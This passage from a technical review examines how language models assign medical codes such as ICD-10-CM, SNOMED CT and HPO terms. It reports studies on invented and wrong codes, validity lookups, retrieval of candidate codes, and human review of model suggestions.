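The hypotheses for the general category may also be part of the problem. They describe diseases that affect the whole body, with symptoms such as fever and fatigue. A throat infection and a lung biopsy do not fit that description, and the corpus seems to use the category partly for texts that do not belong in the other four. Better wording might help, since wording mattered so much in the rheumatology study, but it is hard to write a hypothesis that means "none of the above" for a model that scores each category separately.

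Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues recommend splitting the general category into more specific ones or sending its abstracts to a person. The second option needs a way to find those abstracts, because the model recognised only 6% of them. A program could look for abstracts whose five average entailment probabilities are all low, before the softmax rescales them to sum to one. This might catch the throat infection abstract, but probably not the biopsy abstract if the word "biopsy" was enough to give neoplasms a high score.

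## Diagnosis codes and phenotype terms, where the label set runs to thousands

An entailment classifier needs only five comparisons to sort an abstract into one of five categories, but hospital coding uses far longer lists. ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), has about 78,000 codes according to *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025). The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of signs and symptoms used to diagnose rare genetic diseases, has over 17,000 terms.

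Lists this long are impractical to put in a prompt. At about 15 tokens for each code and its description, ICD-10-CM would take more than a million tokens, and the whole list would have to be sent again with every note. Examples in the prompt cover very little of the list, since twenty examples with five codes each show at most 100 codes, or about 0.1%. Without other help, the model has to recall the codes from its training.

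### Non-existent codes and wrong codes

ICD-10-CM codes follow a pattern, so a model can easily invent one that looks real. The table shows five possible answers for a patient who has type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar, and the result when a program looks each one up in the official list.

| Model's answer | What it is | Result of the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| E11.65 | Correct code | Accepted |
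| E1165 | Format error (missing point) | Rejected, unless the program ignores punctuation |
| E11.66 | Hallucinated label: no such code | Rejected |
| E10.65 | Real but wrong: type 1 diabetes | Accepted |
| E11 | Real but too general for billing | Accepted, unless the list has only billable codes |

A lookup takes almost no computation and catches every non-existent code, but it can't detect that E10.65 is for the wrong type of diabetes. Constrained decoding has the same limit. It would block E11.66, but the model might then produce a real code for a different complication.

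### A 2024 test of recalling codes from their descriptions

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, tested how well models recall billing codes. They collected every distinct code that a New York hospital system had used in a year, gave each model the official description of each code and asked for the code itself. The models did not have to read a patient's note or decide which diagnoses mattered.

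The test included 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes. The paper reports non-existent codes as a share of wrong answers. The table converts these figures to shares of all answers, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model, late 2023 | Exact code | Real but wrong | Non-existent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 68% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro | 5% | 60% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 69% | 30% |

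Checking whether each code exists would have missed most of every model's errors. GPT-4 gave more than four real but wrong codes for each one it made up. In a small sample that two doctors checked, about a quarter of GPT-4's wrong codes either meant the same as the right one or were a correct but more general version. Most errors came after the third character, where a code goes from the type of disease to its details.

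GPT-4 did much better on the older edition, ICD-9-CM, where under 2% of its answers were non-existent codes. ICD-9-CM codes are shorter, which leaves less room for invented endings, and they had been in use longer, so the training text probably contained more of them.

The 34% understates how well GPT-4 would do on common diagnoses, because the test counted each code once and half of the codes had appeared nine times or fewer in the year. In a sample of 200 codes weighted by how often the hospitals used them, GPT-4 gave the exact code for 75.5%. But Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, cautioned that models could do worse in real use than on this artificial task.

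### Codes for clinical notes in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still make up codes when they have to rely on memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 68 discharge summaries. The models had to link phrases in the text to SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary in which every concept has a long identification number. In one condition, the prompt marked the phrases, so the models only had to supply the numbers. The table divides their answers as before, using the paper's accuracy and hallucination rates.

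| Model | Correct | Real but wrong | Non-existent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |

The paper's headline range of 20 to 55% is higher because it counts each distinct code once, however often a model used it. The division between correct and wrong codes is less certain than the count of non-existent codes, because only the division depends on the test set's labels. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used that system to label much of the test set. A model that chose a slightly broader concept than the company's system would count as wrong.

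Short names of blood tests, such as MCV (the average size of red blood cells), led to the most invented codes. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with a code from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. One such code, 787-2, does mean MCV, but it is still a hallucinated label because the task permitted only SNOMED CT codes.

SNOMED CT numbers end in a check digit, which a program can calculate from the other digits. In most conditions, this digit was wrong in over 99% of the invented codes, so a program could have detected those codes without the official list. ICD codes have no check digit. Any lookup has to use the current list, because about 4% of the distinct codes the models gave had been valid but were now inactive.

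These rates do not apply to ICD codes, which are much shorter. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* that general models still produce invalid ICD codes when prompted directly, but give no rate.

A German study, *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2026), counted both kinds of error in codes for surgical procedures. The researchers gave GPT-5 reports of 100 operations on meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. They varied the material attached to the prompt and counted a report as correct only if every required code was right. Their "hallucinations" include real codes used for the wrong thing.

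| Material attached | Reports coded correctly | "Hallucinations" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| The official catalogue (662 pages) | 44 | 51 |
| Rules for coding meningioma surgery | 79 | 8 |
| Phrases from 50 earlier reports, with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| All three | 86 | 6 |

The catalogue halved the hallucinations but did not increase the number of correct reports. The model had the official names of the codes but no guidance on when to use them. It may also not have received the whole file, since Lehmann and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, which may pass only parts of a long attachment to the model. The rules and phrases worked much better, probably because they reduced the catalogue to the few codes that matter for one operation. A hospital would need to write such material for every kind of surgery.

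Across all five conditions, the published averages imply 94 non-existent codes and 78 misused ones. Misused codes still appeared in about twice as many answers, 13% against 6%, because answers with non-existent codes averaged about three each.

### Choosing among 20 retrieved candidates

A program can make a short list automatically by searching the vocabulary for each phrase in a note. In *Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Garcia, Westerfield and colleagues, 2024), a system for assigning HPO terms works in four steps:

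1. A language model picks out the phrases that describe the patient's signs and symptoms.
2. If a phrase exactly matches one of 54,000 stored phrases, the program assigns that phrase's HPO term directly.
3. Otherwise, it compares embeddings and retrieves the 20 closest entries.
4. The model sees the phrase, its sentence and the 20 candidates, and chooses the most specific term that fits.

*A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* (2025) gives the example of "bilateral foot drop", which means that the patient cannot lift the front of either foot. The closest term by embedding similarity was "Bilateral clubfoot", a deformity, which scored 0.94, while "Foot drop" scored 0.93. A program that always took the closest term would be wrong, but GPT-3.5 chose "Foot drop" from the candidates.

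Suppose a note says "catches his toes when he walks", and the search returns 20 terms about toes and walking but not "Foot drop". The model picks "Toe walking", a real HPO term for a different problem. Even if the model interpreted the note correctly, it could not choose the right term from that list.

The chance of a correct code is therefore a product:

P(correct) = P(right code is among the 20) × P(model chooses it, given that it is there)

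If the search finds the right code for 900 of 1,000 phrases and the model picks it from the results 90% of the time, 810 phrases get the right code. The model causes 90 of the errors, and the search causes the other 100, which even a perfect model couldn't avoid. If the model chooses only from the search results, all 190 wrong codes are real codes, so checking whether each code exists would catch none of the errors.

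In the study by Garcia and colleagues, retrieval raised Llama 3 70B's F1 from 0.12 to 0.80 on 77 case reports. On the full set, the system assigned 1,624 terms, of which 256 were wrong. Only seven of the wrong terms did not exist, while 163 were related to the right term and 86 were unrelated. The system requires the model to choose from 20 retrieved candidates even when the search has failed, which Garcia and colleagues acknowledge can lead to nonsensical terms. The seven invented terms suggest that the prompt alone imposed this requirement, because restricting the decoder to the candidates would have blocked them.

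*Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) measured the two steps separately, using 437 search queries in Brazilian Portuguese and a primary care classification with about 1,300 codes. Most of the 33 models gave almost no invalid codes. But for 16% of the queries, none of the first ten search results had a correct code, and extending the list to 200 results reduced this only to 13%. Some queries were too vague to have a correct code, so a longer list could not help with those.

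Most of the benefit came from the search. Always taking the first result gave an F1 of 0.80, and the best model raised this to 0.87. GPT-4o scored 0.43 from memory and at most about 0.74 with the search results, which is worse than always taking the first one. The prompt allowed an empty answer if nothing matched, but the models rarely gave one, and some chose a code even for unintelligible queries. For 49% of the wrong codes, a correct code was in the search results. For 35%, no correct code existed, and for 16%, the search had missed it.

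Retrieving five candidates per phrase also nearly eliminated invented codes in the SNOMED CT study. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each. The effect on accuracy is unclear because the paper's measures moved in opposite directions. For Claude Opus 4.6, F1 fell from 61% to 23%, while the average overlap between the model's labelled text and the reference rose from 9% to 15%. If that average counts invented codes as classes with a score of zero, removing them would raise it automatically, as happened with macro F1 for section headings.

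A model can also run the search itself and try again with different words, which might find a match for a phrase like "catches his toes". Larsen, Campbell and colleagues, in *Extraction of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) Concepts from Clinical Notes*, gave five models from 2025 a search tool that returned 15 results at a time. The models gave a wrong or non-existent identifier for 40.9% of the findings without the tool and 7.8% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 19.2% to 0.04%. The researchers used only four notes, which they had written themselves, but ran each model at least 50 times per note both with and without the tool.

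### Genes, diseases and phenotypes in research papers

Yin, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction*, obtained good results without retrieval or a list of permitted terms. They had seven models extract the gene's symbol and name, the disease and the heart defects from 406 papers on 180 genes linked to congenital heart disease. The prompt included detailed instructions and one example record. Average accuracy ranged from 87.7% for GPT-4o to 97.6% for Grok 4.

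Yin and colleagues conclude that the example and instructions greatly reduced hallucinations, inconsistent answers and missing information. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because every run used both. They compare their results with earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', but those used older models and different tasks. Better models could account for much of the difference. Yin and colleagues leave open how much of their success came from the prompt.

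The scoring was also lenient. A field counted as correct if at least one answer from any of a gene's papers matched the reference database. A model could therefore list one correct heart defect and several invented ones and still get full credit, so the 97.6% figure is weak evidence of how often the models invented terms.

The models were also instructed to decline papers unrelated to human genetics, and in a separate test they declined all 406 such papers. Recognizing an unrelated paper is much easier than rejecting 20 codes that all resemble the right one.

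Yin and colleagues discuss forcing future models to choose from a database, citing Garcia and colleagues, who nearly eliminated invented HPO terms. They warn that this could make a model too rigid and cause it to miss unusual descriptions. Their alternatives are to restrict the decoder to the vocabulary or to map each answer to the closest term afterwards, such as "hole in the heart" to "atrial septal defect", a hole between the upper chambers. But "hole in the heart" can also mean a hole between the lower chambers, so, like the heading "neurologic", it cannot be mapped safely without the original text.

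### Checking codes that exist

Some codes are in the official list and describe the patient accurately but are still wrong. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) gives the example of R26.2, difficulty in walking, which is incorrect if the record also has M51.27, a displaced spinal disc that fully explains the symptom. Finding this error requires the coding rules as well as the note. The paper also reports that models tend to give too many codes, and that most of their near misses are at the last one or two levels of the hierarchy. The authors consider extra codes less harmful than missing ones, because a human coder can delete a code more easily than notice an omission.

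Dai and colleagues tested this kind of human review in a Taiwanese hospital, where ten professional coders worked with fine-tuned models for 13 weeks. The coders finished faster with the models' suggestions and remained as accurate as before.
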